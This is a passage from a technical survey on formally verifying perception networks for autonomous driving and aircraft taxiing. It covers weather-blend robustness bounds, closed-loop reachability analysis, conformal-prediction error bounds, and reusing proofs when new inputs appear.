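A pixel with brightness 0.8 in the clear image and 0.6 in fog has brightness 0.7 at $s = 0.5$. The three degraded conditions were fog, night and low sun. Low sun was the harshest condition on one of the two roads, because the terrain put the whole road in shadow.

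Since $s$ is the only unknown, bound propagation can start at the pixels, but the resulting bounds are loose over the full range of $s$. Ghalan and colleagues therefore cut the range into 16 equal pieces, bounded the output on each, and kept the worst value. With four pieces, the bound for one case was 1.07 times the permitted value. A more elaborate bounding algorithm took much longer and helped very little.

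### From a lane margin to a steering tolerance

Their networks output a steering command, so the tolerance has to be a steering error. Ghalan and colleagues derived it from the room in the lane. The lane is 3.500 metres wide and the simulated Tesla Model 3 is 2.164 metres wide, mirrors included. A car in the middle therefore has a margin of

$$\frac{3.500 - 2.164}{2} = 0.668 \text{ metres}$$

on each side. Suppose the steering angle is wrong by a constant $\Delta\delta$. At speed $v$ and with wheelbase $L$, the car's heading drifts at the rate $\frac{v}{L}\Delta\delta$. The heading error grows in proportion to time, and so does the sideways speed, which makes the sideways displacement after $T$ seconds

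$$y(T) = \frac{v^2 T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta$$

Setting $y(T)$ to 0.668 metres and dividing by the maximum steering angle, $\delta_{max} = 70°$ (1.222 radians), gives the tolerance as a fraction of full steering:

$$\delta_{tol} = \frac{2L \cdot 0.668}{v^2\, T^2\, \delta_{max}} = \frac{2 \cdot 3.005 \cdot 0.668}{8.94^2 \cdot 1.85^2 \cdot 1.222} \approx 0.0120$$

This is about 0.84 degrees at the wheels. The car drives at a constant 8.94 metres per second (20 miles per hour). An error persists for $T = 1.85$ seconds before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues fitted $T$ to their test drives on the first road, a highway, rather than deriving it from the geometry.

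The tolerance $\delta_{tol}$ applies to the average change in steering over a lap. The change at each camera position is the difference between the network's steering on the blended image and its steering on the clear one. Because these differences are averaged, a brief swerve to the left cancels one to the right. The verifier allows a different strength $s$ at every position, and the network passes if no combination of strengths pushes the average beyond the tolerance. An earlier version of the test used only the worst image, but it rejected networks that drove well.

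Ghalan and colleagues measure deviation from the network's own output in clear weather, whereas Cheng uses the label as the reference. A network that steered off the road in clear weather and gave the same output in fog would have a deviation of zero, so Ghalan and colleagues test clear-weather driving separately.

### What carries over to affordances

The blends and the 16 pieces work for any numerical output, including a lane offset or a waypoint. The steering tolerance has to pass through the controller first. DeepDriving's steering rule is linear in the angle and the offset from the lane centre, so if $\text{err}$ is the error in each and $C$ gives steering as a fraction of its maximum, the requirement becomes

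$$\left|\,\text{err}_{\text{angle}} - \frac{\text{err}_{\text{dist}}}{\text{road\_width}}\,\right| \le \frac{\delta_{tol}}{C}$$

This is a linear condition on the outputs, which verifiers handle well. It is also less strict than a separate limit on each affordance, because errors in the two terms can cancel.

Joint limits of this kind can determine whether a proof succeeds. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) verified a network that locates 23 points on a parked aircraft. Another program uses these points to compute the aircraft's position. The image sets were also blends, between an original photograph and copies with people or vehicles pasted in. The table shows the results for one pasted object that did not cover the aircraft. The "tested" column gives the share of images for which 100 random blends all stayed within tolerance.

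| Position tolerance | Proved, joint limit | Proved, separate limits | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (10° and 4 m, with 20 m in one direction) | 99.5% | 47.5% | 100% |
| Half | 99.0% | 0% | 100% |
| One fifth | 71.6% | 0% | 100% |
| One tenth | 10.3% | 0% | 88.7% |

At the strictest tolerance, the proof failed for most of the images that passed the test. Luo and Liu attribute these failures to loose bounds. A lane-keeping network could have the same problem because it needs tolerances well under a metre.

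### The CARLA results

Ghalan and colleagues trained two networks for each of two roads, a highway and an urban arterial road with tighter corners. One network learned from clear images only, the other from all four conditions. Each learned by imitating a larger network and had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. The car then drove three laps in each condition, with the disturbance at full strength.

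| Road | Training images | Condition | Furthest from lane centre (limit 0.67 m) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Fog | 0.40 m | Passed |
| Highway | Clear only | Night | Left the lane | Refused |
| Highway | Clear only | Low sun | Left the lane | Refused |
| Highway | All four | Fog | 0.11 m | Passed |
| Highway | All four | Night | 0.26 m | Passed |
| Highway | All four | Low sun | 0.16 m | Passed |
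| Arterial | Clear only | Fog | Left the lane | Refused |
| Arterial | Clear only | Night | Left the lane | Refused |
| Arterial | Clear only | Low sun | Left the lane | Refused |
| Arterial | All four | Fog | 0.59 m | Refused |
| Arterial | All four | Night | 0.30 m | Refused |
| Arterial | All four | Low sun | 0.67 m | Passed |

All four networks also drove well in clear conditions, where the bound passes automatically because the deviation is zero by definition.

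The bound agreed with the drives in all six highway cases and four of the six arterial ones. The highway result is partly circular, because the time constant $T$ comes from the steering errors at which cars began to leave the lane on that same road. But the highway verdicts stay the same over a range of $T$ whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end, so they don't depend on fitting $T$ precisely. The arterial road is the fairer test, since Ghalan and colleagues kept $T$ unchanged there. One of the four arterial agreements is still worrying, because the network that passed under low sun had used almost all of the margin, while the night case that the bound rejected had more than half of it left.

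### Failures at intermediate strengths

On the arterial road, the clear-trained network's average steering deviation was 0.69 of the tolerance in full-strength fog and 0.37 under full-strength low sun, so a check of the rendered images alone would have passed both cases. The deviation was larger at intermediate strengths, peaking at 1.01 times the tolerance at a fog strength of 0.41 and at 1.87 times the tolerance at a low-sun strength of 0.60.

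The thickest fog was not the worst case for this network, although engineers might assume it would be. This is a good argument for covering the whole range of strengths.

The drives do not support Ghalan and colleagues' use of the intermediate strengths to explain why the car left its lane in both conditions. Nobody drove at 0.41 or 0.60. The car left its lane at full strength, where the average deviation was comfortably within tolerance. The refusals were therefore correct, but the laps never tested the reason for them, and they show that a deviation within tolerance is not enough to keep the car in its lane. The highway's low-sun failure seems to follow the same pattern, because no single strength there took the average out of tolerance.

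One likely cause is the averaging. The tolerance describes an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, but the average runs over a whole lap, which has 133 camera positions on the arterial road. Suppose the network steers too far left by ten times the tolerance at ten neighbouring positions and steers perfectly at the other 123. The average error is $100/133$, or 0.75 of the tolerance, so the network passes, even though an error of ten times the tolerance would use up the margin in about 0.6 seconds. An average over a sliding window of a few seconds would fit the derivation better, but the camera positions would have to be closer together. They are eight control steps apart, which at this speed is 1.6 seconds or about 14 metres.

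The fog result is also very close to the limit. Deviations relative to the tolerance grow with $T^2$, so reducing $T$ from 1.85 to 1.83 seconds would lower the fog figure from 1.01 to 0.99. The low-sun figure would still be above the limit, at 1.23, even with $T = 1.5$ seconds, roughly the human reaction time that Ghalan and colleagues cite for comparison.

### Two networks that drove well but failed the bound

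The network trained on all four conditions drove the arterial road successfully in fog and at night, yet the bound did not certify either case. The average stays within tolerance at any single strength, but Ghalan and colleagues found sequences, with a different strength at each camera position, that push it to 1.179 in fog and $-1.210$ at night. These values are the network's actual outputs on the blended images, not a result of loose arithmetic, so no sound method could certify either case under this criterion.

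The refusals matter only if such sequences can occur. In these sequences, the fog can switch between thin and thick every 14 metres, always to whichever strength steers the car further in the same direction. CARLA applies one fog setting to the whole road, so no test drive could reproduce this. Real fog does come in patches, and street lamps make the light vary along a road at night, but neither is likely to match the network's weaknesses so exactly.

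An intermediate option would be to limit how much the strength may change from one position to the next. This should be easy to compute. The verifier already has a bound for each of the 16 pieces at each of the 133 positions, 2,128 bounds in all, and a standard shortest-path algorithm can find the worst sequence that moves by at most one piece at a time. If the strength can change freely, the verifier only has to find the worst strength at each position and add up the results, because the positions contribute separately to the average. It doesn't have to try every combination of strengths. Ghalan and colleagues point out that ten strengths at each of 133 positions make $10^{133}$ combinations, far too many to drive.

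### How well a blend represents real fog

Fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, use the standard formula for this, in which the share of light that reaches the camera from an object at distance $d$ is $e^{-\beta d}$, and the fog's own brightness replaces the rest. Their densest fog has $\beta = 0.06$ per metre, which gives a visibility of about 50 metres. In a half-strength blend of this fog with the clear image, the object's share is $(1 + e^{-\beta d})/2$, which never drops below one half. The last column shows a real, thinner fog that matches the blend at 10 metres:

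| Distance | Dense fog | Half-strength blend | Thinner real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 77% | 77% |
| 50 m | 5% | 52% | 28% |
| 100 m | 0.2% | 50% | 8% |

In the blend, a bend 100 metres ahead is still half visible, but uniform fog that dimmed nearby markings this much would obscure the bend more. Blends of day and night are just as artificial, since they combine faint daylight with faint headlights. The worst strengths Ghalan and colleagues found, 0.41 and 0.60, both produce such artificial blends.

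Their preliminary work gives a reason to take this seriously. They first tried the standard fog formula instead of rendered images. It reproduced CARLA's fog fairly well, accounting for 85% of the variation in the road area, but the network's output changed far more with the formula than with the rendered fog, so images that look alike can still produce different steering. Rendering thinner fog and comparing the network's output on it with the output on the blend would test this directly, but they report no such comparison.

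Shorter blends would help. Panwar and colleagues render each scene from identical positions in clear air and at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres, so an engineer could verify the line from each density to the next instead of one line from clear air to dense fog. Halfway between the two thickest fogs, the blend lets through 14% of the light from an object 50 metres away, compared with 11% for a real fog that matches the blend at 10 metres.

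Even a perfect match with the simulator would not show how well the simulator matches reality. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested many networks that label each pixel of a street image, to see whether those that did well on artificial weather also did well on real weather. The correlation was 0.867 for snow but only 0.349 for fog, and 0.270 between artificial brightness changes and real night. These figures don't apply directly to CARLA, because the study used simple image filters, which are cruder than CARLA's renderer. But fog and night, where the filters did worst, are two of the three conditions in the CARLA study. Real photographs are hard to use instead, because it is difficult to change only the weather. Ghalan and colleagues considered a dataset that pairs bad-weather images with clear ones of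 the same places, but the images in each pair come from separate drives, so the camera position and traffic also differ.

Parameshwaran and Wang instead taught their image generator the disturbances by retraining it on pictures with altered brightness, rotation, shifts and motion blur. They then verified the driving network over the resulting set of generated images. This set can combine several disturbances, which a single line can't, but the proof again depends on the generator.

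### Small networks and fixed camera positions

The results are also limited to small networks. Ghalan and colleagues never verified the larger networks that the small ones imitate, and extra layers made the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times wider at the same number of neurons. Good small networks were also hard to obtain for the arterial road. The team trained 16 more on all four conditions and drove them for 83 laps against a stricter standard, but none passed. The car learned only to steer, at one fixed speed, and the arterial results exclude both intersections.

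The limited set of camera positions may be the more serious gap. The proof covers every strength of fog, but only for images taken from the recorded positions. Once a car has drifted 30 centimetres to the left, the bound no longer applies to what its camera sees. This could also help explain why the clear-trained network left the lane in full-strength fog despite a small average deviation.

Newer methods can cover a range of camera positions. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the colour of every pixel over a range of camera positions and angles in a reconstructed 3D scene, such as a sideways shift of 10 centimetres. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) derives pixel bounds directly from the camera's motion, without a simulator, and applies them to a runway classifier. Homographies relate two views of a flat surface, so the approach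 might suit road markings better than other traffic. For robot arms, *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) measures the largest change in the robot's action when the camera shifts or turns within fixed limits, which is close to the quantity needed to verify a lane-keeping network. Its guarantee is statistical because it samples camera positions at random.

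## From a bounded output to a vehicle that stays in its lane

The proofs and bounds described so far cover one image at a time, but each output moves the car, which changes the next image. To verify this closed loop, engineers have to include the controller and the car's motion in the proof.

### How a constant bias moves the car

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, use a standard model of a steered car that is simple enough to work through by hand. On a straight road, let $y$ be the front axle's distance from the lane centre and $\theta$ the car's heading relative to the lane, both positive to the left. Their controller, a common design called the Stanley controller, cancels the heading and adds a correction for the offset. For small angles, it turns the front wheels by

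$$\delta = -\theta - \frac{k}{v}\,y$$

where $v$ is the speed and $k$ a tuning constant. The front axle moves in the direction $\theta + \delta$, so after a time step $\Delta t$ its offset is

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + v\,\Delta t\,(\theta_t + \delta_t) = (1 - k\,\Delta t)\,y_t$$

With $k = 1$ per second and ten steps a second, the car removes a tenth of its offset at each step.

Now suppose the network always reports the car $b$ metres too far to the right and its heading $c$ radians too far to the right. The controller steers left to correct errors that don't exist:

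$$y_{t+1} = (1 - k\,\Delta t)\,y_t + k\,\Delta t\left(b + \frac{v}{k}\,c\right)$$

The car settles at an offset of $b + \frac{v}{k}c$. For example, $b$ could be 0.2 metres, slightly more than DeepDriving's average error for the current lane's markings, with a heading bias $c$ of 1 degree (0.0175 radians) and a speed $v$ of 20 metres per second. A car that starts at the lane centre is then 0.36 metres to the left after one second and 0.53 metres after three, and it settles at 0.55 metres. The wheels never turn by more than about 1.6 degrees, so no single command comes close to "steer far left". At 30 metres per second, the car settles at 0.72 metres with the same two errors, which is more than the 0.67-metre margin in the CARLA study.

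Most of this drift comes from the heading bias, because the factor $v/k$ multiplies it. In the settled state at 20 metres per second, the network outputs a position 0.35 metres left of centre and a heading 1 degree to the right. These readings cancel in the controller, so the wheels stay straight. A consistency check could detect the fault, since a car that really pointed 1 degree to the right would move 0.35 metres to the right every second.

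A real network's bias also changes with the car's position. Training drives usually stay near the lane centre, so the network may be less accurate on images taken further from it. If the network also outputs only half of the true offset, the car in the example settles at 1.10 metres instead of 0.55. An error bound measured on images from the lane centre would not account for this.

If the errors vary but $|b + \frac{v}{k}c|$ never exceeds some value $E$, a car that starts within $E$ of the centre stays within $E$. This is a closed-loop proof in miniature. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, give the general form for linear systems. In slightly simplified notation, if $X_t$ contains every state the vehicle can be in at step $t$, then

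$$X_{t+1} = (A + BF)\,X_t \;\oplus\; (-BF)\,[-\eta, \eta] \;\oplus\; W$$

Here $A$ and $B$ describe the vehicle's motion, $F$ is the controller's gain, $\eta$ bounds the perception error, and $W$ contains outside disturbances such as wind. The symbol $\oplus$ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other. The perception error enters at every step, so the controller has to shrink the set fast enough to compensate. Computing such sets step by step is called reachability analysis.

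Finding $\eta$ is the hard part. Wang and colleagues compute it by bounding the network's output under a disturbed input, but they assume that the network is exactly right on the undisturbed image, which removes the constant bias from the problem. They also tested the two halves of the method separately, and for the perception half they used a network that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even.

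### Allowed errors for each position of a car

Hsieh and colleagues work backwards from the safety requirement to calculate which perception errors the controller can tolerate in each state. Their main test used a simulated Polaris GEM e2, a small electric car. A network called LaneNet marks the lane pixels in a camera image, and further software fits curves to them and computes the car's offset and heading. The controller receives the same two affordances, although this is not strictly direct perception.

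The method needs the controller's code, a model of the car's motion, and images with known positions:

1. Divide the car's states into cells. One of the grids had 80 cells, each covering 0.3 metres of offset and 3 degrees of heading, for offsets up to 1.2 metres and headings up to 15 degrees on either side.
2. In each cell, collect at least 300 images and fit a linear function from the true offset and heading to the readings. This captures the typical bias in that cell.
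3. Use a solver to find the smallest departure from the typical reading that could violate the safety requirement at the next step.
4. Allow all readings closer than that. They form a disc around the typical reading.
5. Check the controller's code with a program verifier, letting the reading be anything in the disc.
6. Run the perception software on new images and count how many readings fall inside the disc.

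The safety requirement was that the car's tracking error must not grow from one step to the next. In the main test, the tracking error was the size of the steering angle the controller would command if its readings were perfect, up to the steering limit.

Steps 1 to 5 prove that the controller meets the requirement for every allowed reading, but they don't prove that the actual readings are allowed. That was only measured. On the finest grid, with 160 cells, more than 90% of the readings were allowed in several cells, but in a band of cells running through the lane centre, very few were allowed.

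The weak band exists because the requirement doesn't let the tracking error grow. When the car is centred and parallel to the lane, the tracking error is zero, so any misreading increases it. The disc shrinks to a point, and even an excellent network fails. The same happens when the car is off centre but already heading back at just the right angle. Hsieh and colleagues consider the failure near the centre unimportant because the car is safe there, which is reasonable but doesn't apply to the off-centre part of the band. When they measured the tracking error as the combined size of the offset and heading errors, the band shrank to a spot around the centre. A requirement that lets small errors grow a little, like the limit $E$ in the recursion, would suit an imperfect network better.

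The 90% is a share of images, and Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading it as the probability of a safe drive. If 90% of readings are allowed and errors are independent, the chance that ten in a row are allowed is only 35%. However, a reading outside the disc means only that the tracking error may grow for one step, not that the car leaves the road. The test images covered only straight roads, with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn.

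An engineer could also use the discs to set the conditions for a proof about the network itself. For one cell, the road condition $\varphi$ would be "the car is 0.9 to 1.2 metres left of centre and points 12 to 15 degrees to the left", and the risk condition $\psi$ would be "the output is outside the allowed set". Since $\psi$ must be linear, the engineer would have to fit a polygon inside the disc and run one proof for each side. This would replace the measured share with a proof from the cut layer onward, but it would need a reliable characterizer for every cell.

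### Generated images for a taxiing aircraft

The next approach adds a model of the camera to the control loop. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a Cessna 208B aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second in a flight simulator. A network reads images from a camera on the right wing and outputs the aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line and its heading error. A linear rule converts these into a steering angle, so this is direct perception in the full sense.

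Katz and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They collected 10,000 images from random positions and headings along 200 metres of runway, and reduced each to 8 by 16 grey pixels.
2. They trained an image generator that takes the aircraft's position and heading as inputs. Two further inputs stand for everything else that changes the picture, such as where the dashes of the centre line fall.
3. They trained a smaller generator, with four layers of 256 ReLUs, to imitate the first one, because verification tools could not handle the original design.
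4. They joined the small generator to the perception network, which gave a combined network with only four inputs.
5. They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed the smallest and largest steering angle possible in each.
6. From these angles and the equations of motion, they worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeated this step by step.

The aircraft provably stays on the runway for its whole journey if it starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error. The runway extends 10 metres to either side of the centre line. If the aircraft starts within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for starting points near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no room to turn.

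All this holds only for images the generator can produce. To estimate what the generator misses, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest generated image to each training image. Most training images had a close match, and the worst mismatch was a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. But a close match doesn't guarantee a similar output, since networks can react strongly to small changes in pixels. One remedy would be to also verify a small neighbourhood around every generated image, and they list combining the generator with pixel noise as future work.

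The comparison also doesn't cover images unlike the training set. Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, object that neither this approach nor the allowed-error sets account for differences between the model and real sensor data. They add a second learned model that turns clean simulated measurements into noisy ones. They train a generator for blur or changed contrast. A continuous network is a poor fit for abrupt faults, such as laser beams that bounce off metal and never return, so for these they train a classifier to predict which measurements the fault will affect.

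They tried this on a simulated toy problem and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with laser scans recorded in a real environment. With an added network that removes noise, they verified that the small car could drive safely despite the lost beams. The noise model is also learned, so it can miss things, but engineers can test it more meaningfully than by comparing pixels. Waite and colleagues do this by running the perception or control software on real and modelled measurements and comparing its outputs. For a lane-keeping network, this would show whether generated images lead to the same offset and heading as real ones.

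### Error bounds from recorded runs

The remaining approach measures how large the perception errors are and uses the result in the motion analysis, without needing an image model. The difficulty is turning error rates for single images into a probability for a whole run.

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculated the probability that an aircraft using Boeing's experimental taxiing system, which relies on the TaxiNet network, would leave the taxiway. They sorted the aircraft's heading into three classes and its position into five, then used 11,108 labelled images to count how often the network confused the classes. When the aircraft was heading straight, the network classified its heading correctly in 67.5% of cases and as left in 30.4%. These frequencies replace the camera and the network in a model of the aircraft's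 motion. A standard tool then calculates the probability from this model, taking less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

They also modelled a runtime check that discards suspicious images and takes new ones. About 82% of the images passed, and the network's accuracy on heading rose from 70% to 76%, which lowered the calculated probability of an unsafe state.

The model's weakness is that it draws each step's error independently of the last. In the lane-keeping example, suppose the combined error $b + \frac{v}{k}c$ is drawn this way, with a standard deviation of 0.55 metres. The errors then largely cancel, and the car's offset has a standard deviation of only 0.13 metres, whereas a constant error of 0.55 metres moves the car by the full amount. Low sun or a tilted camera can bias every image in a drive, so a model with independent errors could make the car look much safer than it is.

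*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite et al., 2025) avoids this problem by treating a whole run as one observation. Conformal prediction turns past errors into a bound on the next one. It sorts the errors from $N$ earlier runs and takes the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. If the new run comes from the same conditions as the old ones, its error stays within this bound with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. With 99 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is the 95th smallest error.

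Their method takes recorded runs with true states and perception outputs, plus known equations for the vehicle and its controller:

1. Divide the states into regions. A search algorithm picks boundaries that keep the bounds tight, especially where the vehicle spends most time and early in the run.
2. For each run, note the largest perception error in each region.
3. Give each region $i$ a permitted failure probability $\alpha_i$, so that together they add up to $\alpha$. Conformal prediction on separate runs then gives an error bound $\eta_i$ for the region.
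4. Compute all states the vehicle can reach if the error in region $i$ may be anything between $-\eta_i$ and $\eta_i$.

The vehicle stays inside the computed sets for the whole run with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. This holds however the errors within a run depend on each other, because each run contributes only its largest error per region.

Geng and colleagues aimed for 95% in two tests, neither of which used a lane camera. One was Mountain Car, a standard toy problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A network estimates the car's position from blurred pictures of the scene. The other was a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using laser scans. Each test had 4,000 runs, half of them kept for checking the bounds. The table compares the new method with an earlier one whose bounds depend on time instead of the vehicle's state. For each method,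 it gives the version whose reachable sets have the smallest total size, since smaller sets allow stronger safety claims.

| Test | Bounds depend on | Total size of reachable sets | Test runs within the bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | State (7 regions) | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car | Time | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car | State (9 regions) | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
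| Racing car | Time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

The gain was clear for Mountain Car, though the computation took five times as long. For the racing car, the sets were almost the same size, and the guaranteed distance from the wall grew by only about a centimetre, to 21 centimetres. Using too few regions can make the sets larger. With two regions, the Mountain Car sets were almost twice as large as with the time-based method.

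A 95% guarantee is far too weak for a car on the road. The racing-car runs lasted 50 steps at ten steps a second, so the guarantee allows a 5% chance of exceeding the bounds in every five seconds of driving. When that happens, the proof no longer applies, though the car won't necessarily crash. A stronger guarantee needs many more runs, because conformal prediction gives a finite bound only if the number of runs $N$ is at least $1/\alpha - 1$. For a failure probability $\alpha$ of one in a million, that is 999,999 runs. Dividing the states into regions raises the requirement further. If seven regions share the 5% equally, each needs at least 139 runs, compared with 19 in total without the division.

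### When conditions change after the measurements

Conformal prediction requires the new run to come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. If engineers record runs in summer and the car then drives in snow, the 95% guarantee no longer holds. The Mountain Car test doesn't address this because the blur, though new to the perception network, was the same in the runs used to set the bounds and the runs used to check them. Păsăreanu and colleagues likewise assume that the mix of images stays fixed.

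A runtime monitor may recognise some unfamiliar conditions, but it doesn't show whether the closed-loop guarantee still holds in them. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) propose a way to check this in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. They describe their guarantee as adapting to conditions at test time, but the adjustment happens offline, using data that engineers collect beforehand in the new environment.

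Peper and colleagues use a model like the one for TaxiNet, but replace each error frequency with an interval. If the network misreads a position in 3 of 100 images, the true probability could easily be 1% or 8%, so the interval covers that whole range. A verification tool then finds the lowest probability of success across all combinations of values in the intervals. For the new environment, they estimate the error probabilities again from new data and calculate how likely these are to lie inside the old intervals. They conclude with confidence $1 - \gamma$ that the system succeeds in the new environment with a probability of at least $1 - \beta$.

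New data change only the confidence $1 - \gamma$. The method doesn't calculate a lower success probability for harder conditions. When the confidence drops sharply, engineers learn that the old guarantee is unreliable, but not how safe the system still is, and they have to build and verify a new model.

In the main test, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint that it could locate only imprecisely, and the model guaranteed success in at least 58% of runs. Four new datasets from the original environment gave confidences between 0.65 and 0.78. Peper and colleagues then added a large constant bias to the agent's estimates in ten other environments, where the agent succeeded in 2.5% to 50.5% of runs. The confidence was zero in all ten, so the method detected that the guarantee had failed.

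These were easy cases, however. Peper and colleagues left out smaller biases because they could not tell whether the guarantee still held there. A car would often meet such smaller changes, for example when lane markings fade or a camera shifts slightly in its mount. The reported confidences are also medians over the cells into which they divided the agent's positions, so up to half the cells may have scored lower, although the theorem behind the method requires the error probabilities to fit the intervals in every cell. They chose the median because cells with little data scored very low even when the conditions had not changed.

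They also applied the method to Mountain Car with noisy images, where it guaranteed success with a probability of 99.9% from certain starting points. In the two they report, the car is already well up the final slope and moving towards the goal at or near top speed. Every new environment also requires images with known true positions, which a test vehicle can record with an accurate positioning system but an ordinary car usually cannot.

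## Extending a proof when new inputs appear

When a car meets scenes that its engineers never recorded, the proof for its network stays valid but doesn't cover them. Suppose the runtime monitor has logged frames whose cut-layer values lie outside the recorded feature set. The engineers could add these values to the set and rerun the whole verification, but this can take very long for a large network, and new frames will keep arriving. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) asked how much of the original proof engineers can reuse.

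In one of their two problems, the network $f$ stays the same. The first proof showed that $f(x)$ lies in the safe set $D_{out}$ for every $x$ in the verified set $D_{in}$. The monitor has since found new inputs $\Delta_{in}$, and the question is whether

$$f(x) \in D_{out} \quad \text{for every } x \in D_{in} \cup \Delta_{in}.$$

Adding inputs in this way is called domain enlargement. Cheng and Yan give three conditions, Propositions 1 to 3, each of which is enough to prove that the network is still safe with the added inputs. If a condition fails, the network may still be safe, but the engineers need another way to prove it.

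### What to save from the first proof

The first two propositions need a state abstraction for each layer, which is a stored region $S_i$ that contains every value the layer can take on the verified inputs. The regions form a chain:

- Every input in $D_{in}$ leads to a value in $S_1$.
- Every value in $S_i$ leads to a value in $S_{i+1}$.
- The last region, $S_n$, lies inside $D_{out}$.

Bound propagation produces such a chain as it works through the layers. An exact solver, such as a MILP solver, may establish only that no counterexample exists, so engineers who use one would also have to store a region for some layer and prove that every value in it leads to a safe output. If the proof relies on a characterizer, the regions must also include the characterizer's neurons.

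Proposition 3 needs a Lipschitz constant $\ell$, which caps how fast the output can change:

$$|f(x_1) - f(x_2)| \le \ell\,|x_1 - x_2| \quad \text{for all inputs } x_1, x_2.$$

Other by-products of a proof can become invalid when the input set grows. Cheng and Yan mention cuts, which are extra constraints that a MILP solver derives to speed up its search. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store combinations of ReLU modes that a solver has found impossible. They prove that these combinations remain impossible when the input set shrinks, but they can become possible when it grows. For example, a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1.05)$ is never active while $x_1$ stays below 1, but it becomes active when $x_1$ reaches 1.1.

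### Proposition 1: an exact check of two layers

Every value in $S_2$ leads to a safe output, whichever input produced it. Proposition 1 therefore says that the property holds on the larger set if all of its inputs still land in $S_2$ after two layers:

$$g_2(g_1(x)) \in S_2 \quad \text{for every } x \in D_{in} \cup \Delta_{in}.$$

The later layers need no new analysis. Cheng and Yan illustrate this with part of a small network that has two inputs. Both inputs originally range over $[-1, 1]$, and new data extend this to $[-1, 1.1]$. The last column gives the true ranges:

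| Neuron | Old interval | New interval | True range on the larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2)$ | $[0, 3]$ | $[0, 3.1]$ | $[0, 3.1]$ |
| $n_2 = \text{ReLU}(-2x_1 + x_2)$ | $[0, 3]$ | $[0, 3.1]$ | $[0, 3.1]$ |
| $n_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 2.1]$ | $[0, 2.1]$ |
| $n_4 = \text{ReLU}(2n_1 + 2n_2 - n_3)$ | $[0, 12]$ | $[0, 12.4]$ | $[0, 6.2]$ |

The stored region for $n_4$ ends at 12, so the new interval bound of 12.4 breaks the old chain. But interval arithmetic gets 12.4 by setting $n_1$ and $n_2$ to 3.1 at the same time, which no input can do. A large $n_1$ needs a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$, and a large $n_2$ needs the opposite. An exact solver takes this into account. It searches for values that satisfy

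$$
\begin{aligned}
&-1 \le x_1 \le 1.1, \qquad -1 \le x_2 \le 1.1,\\
&n_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2), \qquad n_2 = \text{ReLU}(-2x_1 + x_2),\\
&n_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad n_4 = \text{ReLU}(2n_1 + 2n_2 - n_3),\\
&n_4 \ge 12.
\end{aligned}
$$

With each ReLU written as linear constraints and a binary variable (the big-M encoding), the solver finds no solution. The true maximum of $n_4$ is 6.2, at $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = 1.1$, so $n_4$ stays inside its stored region. In a full network, every neuron in the second layer must pass the same test. This could be slow for layers as wide as DeepDriving's, which would need 4,096 checks, each with up to 4,096 binary variables from the layer before.

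The check covers two layers because checking only one would not help. When the inputs vary independently, interval arithmetic already gives the exact range of each first-layer neuron. The neuron $n_1$ can reach 3.1, so no more precise method can bring its upper bound under 3. Cheng and Yan observe that existing sound methods can lose precision after two nonlinear layers, and an exact method can recover some of that precision.

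The proof still holds here because the stored upper bound on $n_4$ was 12, well above its maximum of 6 on the original inputs. If the engineers had stored the exact range $[0, 6]$, the new maximum of 6.2 would have fallen outside it. Tighter regions make a first proof more likely to succeed, but they leave less room for new inputs.

### Checking only the new inputs

The first proof already covers $D_{in}$, so it is enough to check $\Delta_{in}$. In the example, the new inputs form two thin strips along the edge of the old square:

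- In the first strip, $x_1$ lies in $[1, 1.1]$ and $x_2$ in $[-1, 1.1]$. The weighted sum in $n_2$ is at most $-0.9$, so $n_2 = 0$ and $n_4 \le 2 \cdot 3.1 = 6.2$.
- In the second strip, $x_1$ lies in $[-1, 1]$ and $x_2$ in $[1, 1.1]$. The weighted sum in $n_1$ is at most $-1$, so $n_1 = 0$ and again $n_4 \le 6.2$.

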